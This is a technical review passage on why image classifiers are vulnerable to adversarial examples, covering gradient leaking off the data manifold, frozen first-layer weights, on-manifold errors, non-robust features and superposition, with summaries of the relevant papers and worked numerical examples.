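Suppose one class has x₁ between −1 and 3 and x₂ = 0.1, while the other has x₁ between −3 and 1 and x₂ = −0.1. The classes overlap along x₁, so only x₂ separates them completely. The table compares a classifier that has just learned to label every point correctly with the one that has the largest margin.

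| Score | Angle of the gradient to the main direction | Distance of the closest point | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 12x₂ | 85° | 0.017 | 0.18 |
| x₂ | 90° | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With enough training steps, logistic regression approaches the second classifier. The most fragile points become six times as robust, but the average distance almost halves and the gradient turns completely away from the main direction. Tanay and Griffin describe the same trade-off in their artificial images, where the SVM with the largest margin had a very small average distance. They recommend fitting the training data less closely, while Haldar and colleagues recommend fitting it more thoroughly.

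A non-linear network can avoid the trade-off because its boundary can run along x₂ = 0 where the classes overlap and turn away from the data elsewhere. Haldar and colleagues plotted the boundary of a small network on two-dimensional data and found that its shape kept improving long after the network reached 100% accuracy. The boundary settled quickly when the classes did not overlap in the main direction.

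They then trained convolutional networks on ordinary images for far longer than usual. On MNIST and the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST, they compared Adam, a common optimiser, with a combination of Adam and KFAC. KFAC is a second-order method that estimates the curvature of the loss and takes larger steps where the loss is flat. They tested the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient of the loss.

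The training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, but accuracy under attack kept rising over 1,000 epochs, and rose much faster with KFAC. The KFAC-trained networks eventually classified about 80% of the digits and 40% of the clothing pictures correctly when PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. Haldar and colleagues quote an earlier figure of 3.5% for an ordinarily trained digit network. On CIFAR-10, they used only Adam, for 4,000 epochs, and report about 60% accuracy against changes of up to 8/255. They cite 0% for ordinary training and 47% for a form of adversarial training.

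It would be remarkable for an ordinary network to outperform an adversarially trained one, and the attack may have overestimated the ordinary network's robustness. During very long training, scores tend to grow and the loss on correctly classified images shrinks towards zero, along with its gradient. If the gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent accurately, PGD can fail even when the boundary is close. An attack that doesn't depend on the size of the loss, such as a decision-based attack, would show whether the boundary had moved.

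The improvement also disappeared when the networks included batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Haldar and colleagues think this is because such networks tend to place all training images at a similar distance from the boundary, instead of maximising the smallest distance. Many modern image networks use batch normalisation, including standard versions of ResNet and DenseNet, and the experiments give no reason to expect that longer training alone would help them.

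### Comparing the predictions

The four explanations make different predictions about training:

| Explanation | When the gradient turns away from the data | Do the low-variance or normal directions predict the label? | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary tilting | While the classifier fits the last difficult training images | In the training set, but not necessarily in new images | More tilt, unless regularisation prevents it |
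| Small-scale features | After the network has learned large-scale features | Yes | More leaking |
| Dimpled manifold | In the first few epochs | Not necessarily | Deeper dimples, but the boundary stays close |
| On-manifold inseparability | Slowly, after the main directions | Yes | A larger margin, though not necessarily less leaking |

The timing of the leak favours the explanations in which networks learn the main directions first. On CIFAR-10, the gradient leaked least after one epoch and more after that. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger set of face photographs, except that the leak shrank for several epochs before it grew. Clinging can't easily explain the later growth, because clinging should end within a few epochs. But the boundary can approach the images even while the gradient is turning towards the data, so these results don't rule out a clinging phase.

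On CIFAR-10, the gradient favours directions 301 to 800 over the flatter ones. Small-scale features, overfitting and on-manifold inseparability all predict this, because each requires some variation in the data. If clinging were the main cause, there would be no obvious reason for the gradient to favour them.

It is harder to tell whether these directions contain real information about the label or just accidents of the training set. Networks trained on adversarial images with the "wrong" labels can still classify ordinary images, which suggests that many perturbations do contain real information, although Shamir and colleagues interpret that experiment geometrically. However, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples that reflect the classifier's errors rather than properties of the data. Both kinds exist, so neither explanation has to cover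 every case. The planted features show that predictive small-scale directions are enough to cause a leak, and the artificial sheet shows that a leak can also arise without them.

The effect of longer training is the least settled question. Li and colleagues found that the leak grew during ordinary training, while Haldar and colleagues found that accuracy under attack rose during very long training. Both results could be correct, because a classifier's margin can grow while its gradient turns further from the data. But Haldar and colleagues didn't report the gradient's direction, and Li and colleagues stopped after 200 to 300 epochs on CIFAR-10. Researchers could settle the question by training the same network for thousands of epochs and tracking both the PCA proportion and the distance to the boundary, using an attack that still works when the loss gradient vanishes.

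## Under what conditions can gradient leaking be proved?

Researchers have proved that the input gradient has a sizeable part perpendicular to the data when the data lie exactly in a flat subspace and the network's first layer is fully connected with random initial weights. Training cannot change the perpendicular part of those weights, so the network keeps a random slope in the perpendicular directions. The proofs give the size of this slope but don't show that it exceeds the tangent part of the gradient. They also don't cover curved manifolds or convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

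### Weights that training cannot change

Some pixels at the edges are black in every MNIST training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so the network's weight on it adds nothing to the score, and gradient descent leaves that weight at its random initial value. If an attacker brightens the pixel, the weight affects the score.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend this argument from single pixels to any flat subspace P that passes through the origin. Their network has one layer of hidden units and gives an input x the score

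N(x) = u₁ max(w₁ · x, 0) + … + u_m max(w_m · x, 0)

The sign of the score decides between two classes. Each w_i is a list of first-layer weights, and each u_i is a single output weight. Four numbers appear in the results:

- d is the number of input values.
- ℓ is the number of dimensions perpendicular to P, so P itself has d − ℓ dimensions.
- m is the number of hidden units.
- k is the number of units that are active at the image x₀, which means that w_i · x₀ is not negative.

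The first-layer weights start as independent Gaussian draws with variance 1/d, a standard choice. The output weights are 1/√m or −1/√m at random, and training leaves them alone. The proof that part of each w_i never changes has three steps:

1. At a training image x, the derivative of the score with respect to w_i is u_i x if the unit is active and zero otherwise. Either way, it is a multiple of x.
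2. Gradient descent therefore changes w_i only by adding multiples of training images. These all lie in P, so the part of w_i perpendicular to P, written ŵ_i, keeps its initial value.
3. For any x in P, ŵ_i · x is zero. The frozen parts therefore have no influence on the training or on which units are active at x₀, and they are still independent random draws when training ends.

*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) had already proved that these weights stay frozen. It also demonstrated the effect on a digit classifier with 98.14% test accuracy. Altering the classifier's first-layer weights along the direction in which MNIST digits vary least did not change the score for a picture of a 2, however large the alteration. The score changed only when the picture was also moved in that direction.

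### How long the perpendicular part is

The input gradient at x₀ is the sum of u_i w_i over the k active units, so its perpendicular part is the sum of u_i ŵ_i. Each of these k terms is an independent random vector with ℓ entries of variance 1/(md). Their sum typically has a squared length of kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16),

length of the perpendicular part ≥ √(kℓ/(2md))

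Suppose we project the CIFAR-10 images onto their 300 main directions before training. Then d is 3,072 and ℓ is 2,772. If half the hidden units are active, the bound is √(0.5 × 2,772/6,144), or about 0.47, and the typical length is 0.67. The chance that the length falls below the bound is less than 1 in 10⁷⁵. The fraction of hidden units that is active matters, but the number of hidden units doesn't.

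The gradient leaking hypothesis is about the size of the perpendicular part relative to the tangent part, but the theorem does not bound the tangent part. Before training, the tangent part in this example typically has length 0.22, which puts 9.8% of the gradient's squared length in the 300 data directions, the same as the random baseline. Training then changes the tangent part but not the frozen weights. If the tangent part tripled to 0.66, the gradient would make an angle of about 45 degrees with the data, and the hypothesis would be false for that network.

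Frozen weights can therefore easily produce a gradient that is at chance level or somewhat closer to the data, as in most of the measurements on real images. They can't easily produce the below-chance gradients on CIFAR-10, which would require training to shorten the tangent part of the gradient relative to the frozen part.

### From a large gradient to a wrong label

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that the boundary is close, because hidden units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation that provably changes the label. For an image with a positive score, it points along

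(sum of ŵ_i over units with negative u_i) − (sum of ŵ_i over units with positive u_i)

Moving in this direction raises the input to every unit that lowers the score and reduces the input to every unit that raises it. For a unit with a negative output weight, its own term in the sum adds ‖ŵ_i‖², about ℓ/d, to its input. The other units' terms are random relative to it and together contribute about √(ℓm)/d, which can be positive or negative. If ℓ is large enough compared with m, the unit's own term is larger than the others combined, so its input rises. The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d).

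The direction depends only on the network's weights, so the same direction works for every point of P, though images with a negative score move the opposite way along it. Apart from the sign, only the length of the step depends on the image. This is a provable case of the universal perturbations that attackers had found by experiment.

This direction differs from the gradient at x₀, which includes only the units active there. Following the gradient could switch on other units, whose effect Melamed and colleagues couldn't bound.

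The perturbation's length is at most

8√2 × |N(x₀)| × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current label. If ℓ is a fixed fraction of d and k′ a fixed fraction of m, this is a constant times the score. The score itself can't grow much for the images closest to the boundary, because the slope of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially. At a score of 10, the slope is only about 0.00005, so training has almost stopped. An image whose values are all about 1 has length √d, so in high enough dimensions the perturbation is tiny by comparison.

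The guarantee is weak for images of realistic size. In the CIFAR-10 example, the condition on ℓ allows at most eight hidden units. If a quarter of the units are active and oppose the label, the bound is about 48 times the score, while an image with values of about 1 has a length of 55. The distance estimated from the gradient is much shorter, about 1.5 times the score. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on ℓ as a limitation of their proof technique. In their experiments, boundaries also ran close to the data for networks that violated the condition.

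### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the perpendicular slope is left over from the random initialization, smaller initial weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that when the initial weights have standard deviation β, the perpendicular part of the gradient is, with high probability, at most β√(2kℓ/m). The standard choice of β is 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. Reducing β to 1/(d√2), which is about 78 times smaller, lowers this bound to 0.018. At that slope, if an image has values of about 1 and a score of at least about 1, a perturbation would need to be about as long as the image to cancel the score.

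L2 regularisation has the same effect during training. At each step it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. Fitting the data counteracts this shrinkage in the other weights but not in the frozen ones, which after T steps have shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^T of their initial size.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, common values for image networks, weight decay multiplies the frozen weights by 0.99995 at each step. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs in batches of 128 takes about 78,200 steps, which would shrink these weights to 2% of their initial size. The learning rate is usually lowered during training, which slows this decay. Even so, networks trained with weight decay remain fragile, so frozen weights are unlikely to be the main cause.

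Melamed and colleagues tested the smaller start on three-layer networks with two datasets. One consisted of random points on a sphere with 28 dimensions, placed in a 784-dimensional space. The other was MNIST projected onto its 32 main directions. They divided the initial first-layer weights by increasingly large factors, trained the networks, and attacked 200 random points in three ways:

- Attacks confined to directions perpendicular to the data needed longer perturbations as the initial weights shrank.
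- Unrestricted attacks also needed longer perturbations.
- Attacks confined to the data subspace needed perturbations of almost the same length as before.

The frozen-weight argument predicts this pattern, since frozen weights have no effect on points inside the subspace.

They also plotted decision boundaries for seven points spaced along a line in the plane. The boundary of an ordinary five-layer network passed close to the points. When they divided the initial weights by three or added L2 regularisation, the boundary became almost perpendicular to the line.

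### Deeper networks and trained output layers

Even if every layer of a fully connected network is trained, the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to the data subspace doesn't change. This holds at any depth, because the derivative of the loss with respect to a first-layer unit's weights is always a multiple of the input, whatever the later layers do. The proof by He and colleagues is for networks of rectified linear units. Their theorems limit how much the output can change when a point leaves the subspace, whereas Melamed and colleagues prove that an attack exists.

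Training the later layers affects the length of the leak. Let s_i be the derivative of the final score with respect to the input of first-layer unit i, and let s be the list of these derivatives. The perpendicular part of the gradient is the sum of s_i ŵ_i. The frozen weights don't affect s, so the perpendicular part has typical length ‖s‖ × √(ℓ/d) with the standard initialization. If training makes the score more sensitive to the first layer, the leak grows, although the frozen weights don't change.

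This growth need not turn the gradient further from the data, because s also multiplies the trained first-layer weights. He et al. analysed both parts in deep networks without non-linear units. From some starting points, the network's overall weights must grow to fit the data, and both parts grow, but the tangent part grows proportionally faster. From other starting points, the weights must shrink, and the tangent part shrinks faster.

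Networks are vulnerable to small perturbations even before training. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved that in untrained networks of fixed depth, a short step along the gradient reverses the sign of the score with high probability. The step's length relative to the image shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. Near the image, such a network behaves almost like a random linear function. They left open whether trained networks do too. For data in a flat subspace, the frozen-weight argument gives a partial answer, because training doesn't change the random first-layer weights in directions perpendicular to the subspace.

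### Data that are not flat

Training leaves the weights unchanged only in directions perpendicular to every training image. If a flat sheet of data does not pass through the origin, every point has the same non-zero component in one direction perpendicular to the sheet. Training can change the weights in that direction, much as it changes a constant term.

Curvature causes a bigger problem. If the data lie on a circle centred on the origin, the radial direction is normal to the data at every point. But the data points have radial components, so training changes the weights in that direction. Only the d − 2 directions perpendicular to the circle's plane stay frozen. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when a curved manifold has small adversarial perturbations normal to it. The 2024 paper on the MALT attack, by Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, also assumes a flat subspace.

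Melamed and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 hold 95% in MNIST. But the remaining 5% is enough to unfreeze the weights. He and colleagues studied what happens when data scatter slightly around the subspace, with standard deviation σ. There are two effects:

- Learning is slow, as in the account of on-manifold inseparability. The time needed to learn the perpendicular weights grows in proportion to 1/σ².
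- The weights that training eventually reaches can be large. In linear regression with N examples, they are of order 1/(σ√N). The scatter matches the labels slightly by accident, and a network needs large weights to exploit such small variations.

For example, with N = 50,000 images and a scatter of σ = 0.001, 1/(σ√N) is about 4.5. Training for longer would then replace the random residue with overfitting, as in boundary tilting.

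On CIFAR-10, some weights may learn so slowly that they are nearly frozen. The average variance of the 300 main directions is about 1,200 times that of the directions beyond the 800th. In a linear model, the weights for those later directions would therefore learn about 1,200 times more slowly.

The first layer of a convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, so a pixel that is black in every image has no weight of its own. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and patches of ordinary photographs vary in all 27 dimensions, so training can change every weight. The frozen-weight theorem therefore does not apply to the DenseNet and Wide-ResNet whose gradients Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

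### The gap between intrinsic and ambient dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that frozen weights stop mattering if training continues for long enough. Under the logistic loss, the trained weights grow without limit while the frozen ones stay the same size, so the frozen weights' share of the total approaches zero. But this can take an extremely long time, because raising the score from 10 to 20 takes roughly e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as many steps as reaching 10.

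Their own theorem covers two-layer networks with both layers trained to convergence, and it doesn't depend on the initial weights. The data form several clusters, each with a single label. Within a cluster, the data vary in q intrinsic dimensions, apart from a little noise. The images have g further dimensions, where g is the dimension gap. Each cluster also has a small random shift that extends into these g dimensions.

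The theorem gives upper limits on the perturbation needed to change a label by moving off the manifold. With q, the number of clusters and the length of the shifts held constant, they behave as follows:

- The l2 length levels off at a constant as g grows.
- The l-infinity length approaches zero, roughly in proportion to √(log(2g)/g).

Increasing g from 3,000 to 150,000, about the change from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, would reduce the l-infinity limit almost sixfold, because the same l2 length is spread over more values, as with enlarged pictures.

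The theorem does not prove gradient leaking in the l2 sense, because its l2 limit for off-manifold perturbations is no smaller than its limit for on-manifold ones. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that the on-manifold limit may be slightly lower. The l-infinity contrast is also less general than it looks, because on-manifold perturbations shrank towards zero too in their simulations, where a random embedding spreads every intrinsic direction over all the coordinates.

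They tested the effect of the gap on real images by adding grey borders to MNIST digits. The borders add dimensions but no information, and the networks became easier to attack. They then trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches at widths of 64, 128 and 320 pixels. The networks became more vulnerable to l-infinity attacks as the resolution rose, even though one estimate of the intrinsic dimension stayed between 21 and 23 and accuracy was about 99%. These tests did not measure the direction of the gradient.

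### Untrained residue or learned features?

In the frozen-weight proof, the leak contains no information about the labels. Li and colleagues instead describe a leak that grows as the network learns small-scale features that predict the label. Both kinds of leak can occur, because the proof assumes data with no perpendicular variation, while Li and colleagues' account depends on such variation.

The dimension-gap theorem is closer to the learned-feature account, although Haldar and colleagues call the perpendicular weights dummy weights. All points in a cluster share the same shift and label, so the shift predicts the label. At convergence, the perpendicular weights are combinations of these shifts and the noise. In Haldar and colleagues' simulations, starting with weights 100 times smaller, or adding weight decay, made the networks only slightly more robust, while smaller initial weights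 clearly helped in the experiments of Melamed and colleagues. This may be because the simulated networks learned the shifts, whereas Melamed and colleagues' data had no perpendicular features to learn.

Three observations suggest that residue is not the main cause of fragility in ordinary image networks. The leak on CIFAR-10 grew after the first epoch, which frozen weights can't easily explain. Removing minor directions with PCA also removes any residue in them, but studies cited in Haldar and colleagues' paper on inseparability found that this did not make networks robust. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network often fools another with different initial weights. Two random residues would be almost perpendicular, so they wouldn't produce such transfer.

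A direct test would train fully connected networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and examine the part of the gradient outside the 300 main directions. The two accounts predict different results:

| Test | Untrained residue | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two networks with different random starts | Nearly perpendicular leaks, with a cosine of about 0.02 | Leaks with a clearly higher cosine |
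| Divide the initial first-layer weights by 10 | Leak about a tenth as long | Leak of similar length |
| Erase the first-layer weights outside the 300 directions after training | Same accuracy on ordinary images | Lower accuracy |

Networks trained on images projected onto the 300 directions would be a control, because any leak outside those directions would have to be residue.

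## Are all adversarial examples off the data manifold?

Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, so gradient leaking can't explain all of them. On images, attacks usually find shorter perturbations by leaving the manifold, but many of these perturbations also contain patterns that help classify natural images. A direction can therefore be nearly perpendicular to the manifold at an image and still carry information about the label.

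### Errors on two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset whose manifold has an exact formula. Its inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a point's class is the sphere it lies on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

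They then searched for errors with an attack that stays on the sphere by rescaling the point to its original distance from the centre after every step. On the inner sphere, the nearest errors it found were on average 0.18 away from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gradient leaking can't explain these errors, since the perturbed points are still on the manifold. The ideal of a gradient within the tangent space also doesn't suit this dataset, because the classes differ only in their distance from the centre, and that distance changes in the direction normal to the spheres. The boundary with the largest margin is a sphere of radius 1.15, and a classifier with that boundary has a gradient perpendicular to the data spheres.

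Gilmer and colleagues attribute the errors to the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, where even a small region comes close to most of the surface. They prove that if a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in 10 million. The limit applies to every classifier, however its errors are arranged, and the trained networks came close to it.

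This effect is probably weaker for photographs, whose manifolds seem to have only a few dozen dimensions. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, an error rate of 1% would allow an average distance of about 0.5. The attack also found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions.

### On-manifold errors in images

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele looked for similar errors in images. They made one dataset with a program that shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, so its manifold is known exactly. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated each class's manifold with a generative model.

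The attack changes the code from which the model generates an image, instead of the pixels. Moving far enough along the manifold can turn a 5 into a real 6, which a classifier would be right to label a 6, so the attack uses a separate model for each class. The resulting images have recognisable changes, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. These images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, in which the changes look like noise.

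Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, the networks made fewer errors on the test set, and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary attacks, which produce off-manifold examples, hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same mistakes a network makes on new images, but found by an attacker.

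They also found that ordinary adversarial perturbations are almost perpendicular to the manifold. For the letters, the closest point on the manifold was nearly always the original image. But a letter can change in only six ways in this dataset, while its image has 784 pixels, so the perpendicular component of a random perturbation would also have 99.6% of the perturbation's length. The result shows that the examples are off the manifold, but not that the network is especially sensitive to perpendicular directions.

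### Splitting the risk

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, separate the two kinds of error mathematically. The adversarial risk R(ε) is the share of inputs that have an error within distance ε. For distances that are small enough for the shape of the manifold, they prove that

R(ε) ≤ R_standard + R_normal(ε) + R_manifold(2ε) + R_nearby(ε)

- R_standard is the ordinary error rate.
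- R_normal is the share of inputs with an error in a direction exactly normal to the manifold.
- R_manifold is the share with an error on the manifold, within twice the distance.
- R_nearby is the share with neither of these errors but with a neighbour on the manifold, within 2ε, that has a normal error.

If R_normal is zero, R_nearby is also zero. A defence that removed every normal error would therefore leave only ordinary mistakes and on-manifold adversarial examples.

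The last term can account for nearly all the risk. Suppose the data lie on a horizontal line of length 1 and all have the same label. The decision boundary is 1 unit above the line, except at 100 evenly spaced dips, where it is 0.05 above the line. Each dip is 0.0001 wide, so together they cover 1% of the line. An attacker who can move a point 0.1 straight up succeeds for only 1% of the points. But every point is within 0.01 of a dip, so an attacker who can also move points slightly sideways succeeds for all of them. Testing each image only along its own normal directions can therefore greatly underestimate the risk from off-manifold perturbations.

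### Training on the wrong labels

An off-manifold perturbation might be meaningless noise, or it might contain information about the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this by training a network on images whose labels looked wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. They chose a target class for each training image and perturbed the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
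3. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class, so a picture of a dog might have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
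| Perturbed images, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because all the images of one class received the same wrong label. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call new dogs cats, and its accuracy will be close to zero. The network in the last row must therefore have learned mostly from the perturbations.

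Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the label in natural images but can be reversed by a small perturbation. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Among five architectures, those that learned more from the relabelled images were more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

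### The geometric reading

Shamir and colleagues explain the same result with their dimpled manifold model, using two classes, cats and guacamole. Suppose all clean images are at height 0. The first network's boundary passes below the cats at height −1 and above the guacamole at height +1, and the network labels everything above the boundary "cat".

The attack pushes the cats down to −2 and the guacamole up to +2. The second network has to put the lowered cats, now labelled "guacamole", below its boundary and the raised guacamole, now labelled "cat", above it. According to the model, its boundary first clings to this warped surface and then forms dimples 1 unit deep, leaving it at −1 near the cats and +1 near the guacamole. The second network therefore has the same boundary as the first and classifies clean images correctly.

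The argument requires the second network to learn this particular boundary. A flat boundary at height 0 would also separate its training images, with twice the margin, but the clean images would lie exactly on it. The initial clinging has to prevent the network from learning that flat boundary, and Shamir and colleagues illustrate this step with a schematic drawing.

They say that their explanation doesn't necessarily contradict the one based on features. The two are compatible only if height predicts the label in natural images. The relabelling experiment can't show whether it does, because the attack itself makes height predictive in the second network's training set. A better test is to check whether clean images already differ in the directions of the perturbations.

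### Do networks need the vulnerable directions?

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) collected DeepFool perturbations for many images and ranked directions by how much of the perturbations each accounted for. They then kept only the components of clean images that lay in the top-ranked directions. With a relatively small number of directions, the networks could often still classify most of the images they normally classified correctly.

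This supports the feature-based explanation. If clean images didn't vary in the vulnerable directions, they would all look the same after this treatment, and no network could tell them apart. But the test uses directions shared by many images, so it doesn't show that every part of every perturbation is useful.

Removing the vulnerable directions should therefore reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank 2,000 ImageNet photographs and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail, then passed them to the network AlexNet. They did the same with adversarial versions of the photographs, which were made to attack AlexNet without the resizing.

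| Width after shrinking | Accuracy on clean images | Labels changed by original perturbations | Labels changed by perturbations 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 97.65% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 95.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 88.30% |

Shrinking seems to protect the network while moderately reducing its accuracy, but most of the protection disappears when the perturbations are ten times as large. At a width of 100 pixels, these larger perturbations are still only about 1.5% of the length of an average image. An attack that took the shrinking into account was as effective as the original attack had been on the unmodified network.

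### Why learning from perturbations can work

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that relabelling can work in a simple case. They consider a network with one hidden layer, trained for an unlimited time on images that are almost perpendicular to one another. Its decision boundary is flat, with the normal

w = λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λ_N y_N x_N

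where each x is a training image, each y is its label (1 or −1), and each λ is a positive weight. The shortest perturbation points along w or directly against it. It is therefore a weighted sum of the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted, and it contains information about both.

When a second network trains on perturbed images with random labels, the contributions of the original images mostly cancel out, because the labels are unrelated to their content. The contributions of the perturbations add up, because each perturbation points along w in the direction that matches its label. For typical new images, the influence of the mislabelled content relative to that of the perturbations shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The argument also holds if the perturbations are added to random noise, so that the second network never trains on a natural image.

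The theorem's conditions are far from those of real training. If all the images have the same length, the theorem requires the cosine of the angle between any two of them to be below 1/(3N), or 1/150,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A 3,072-dimensional space can't contain 50,000 vectors that close to perpendicular.

The perturbations in this theory are combinations of training images, while the leak in the frozen-weight proof is perpendicular to all of them. The theories differ because this one assumes unlimited training, after which the frozen weights no longer matter. In practice, both kinds of perturbation may occur.

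Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to separate perturbations that use features of the data from those that don't. They attacked one network and tested the perturbed images on four others that differed only in their random starting weights. They took a perturbation to contain features of the data if it also changed the other networks' outputs, and called it an adversarial bug if it didn't. On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful attacks when perturbations were very small, while most larger perturbations used features.

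Bugs were also less stable. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to adversarial images, ordinary ones kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Those designed not to fool other networks kept it only 4% of the time and usually returned to the correct label. Frozen random weights would produce bugs, because these weights differ from one network to the next.

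### What counts as off the manifold?

Researchers use "off the manifold" for at least three kinds of direction:

- Natural images don't vary in the direction at all. Brightening a pixel that is black in every image is an example. Such a direction can't help to classify natural images.
- Natural images vary only slightly in the direction. This is how Haldar and colleagues use the term, and the direction may be essential for telling some classes apart.
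- The direction is normal to the manifold at one particular image. It may be tangent to the manifold at another, because the manifold curves. The vertical direction is normal to a circle at the top but tangent to it at the sides.

The gradient leaking hypothesis uses the local meaning of "off the manifold", but the PCA proportion measures how much the whole dataset varies in a direction. Neither shows whether the direction predicts the label.

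If directions of small variance predict the label, even the most accurate classifier can leak. An earlier example had two equally predictive features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05, and a gradient 87 degrees from the main direction. An analysis of normally distributed classes by Ilyas and colleagues implies that the most accurate classifier has this gradient if the features are independent. For example, the large feature could average 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, while the small one averages 0.05 and −0.05.

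| Classifier | Accuracy | Distance from a class average to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 92% | 0.10 |
| Large feature only | 84% | 1.00 |

Ignoring the small feature makes the average image ten times as robust but lowers accuracy by eight percentage points, so the leak in this example is not a failure of training. Starting from the first class's average, (1, 0.05), the attack reaches the boundary near (1, −0.05), where both values are within two standard deviations of both classes' averages. The perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the main direction of the data, but it ends where natural data occur.

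### Other explanations

Salvatore and colleagues found that, across 18 networks, accuracy under attack was higher when the region of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class had fewer dimensions. Nearly all of this region lies off the data manifold, so their explanation of fragility is consistent with gradient leaking in placing most adversarial examples off the manifold, but it gives a different reason why those examples are close to the data.

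Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. Natural images activate few features at once, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can activate many.

Suppose a linear network spreads 100 features of equal length evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps between one feature and all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. A perturbation that exploits all the overlaps changes that feature √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much as a perturbation of the same length that targets only that feature.

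Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks and found that those with more superposition were generally easier to attack. They couldn't control superposition in a full-sized image network, so they couldn't test whether it makes such a network easier to attack. They also suggest that perturbations in the relabelling experiment contain combinations of useful features, which would explain why a new network can learn from them.

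In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features in small networks to predict the best perturbations. The perturbations that attacks found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. The paper describes superposition as sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account with non-robust features. It reports that adversarially trained networks represent fewer features, and that the features they drop tend to interfere more with others.

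In Stevinson and colleagues' simplest artificial task, every input value varies independently, so no direction is off the manifold for the dataset as a whole. But most values are zero in any one input, and an attack can change many of them at once, producing an unusual combination of individually ordinary features.

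## Do the gradients of robust classifiers follow the data?

The gradients of robust classifiers follow the data more closely than those of ordinary classifiers, as the gradient leaking hypothesis predicts. Still, on digits whose manifold is known exactly, about half of a robust gradient's squared length was perpendicular to the manifold. Training a network to have gradients that follow the data can also make it more robust. But a gradient that looks meaningful doesn't prove that a network is robust, because attacks have broken several defences whose gradients looked meaningful.

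### Gradients as pictures

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed input gradients as images for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks traced edges and other features that people notice.

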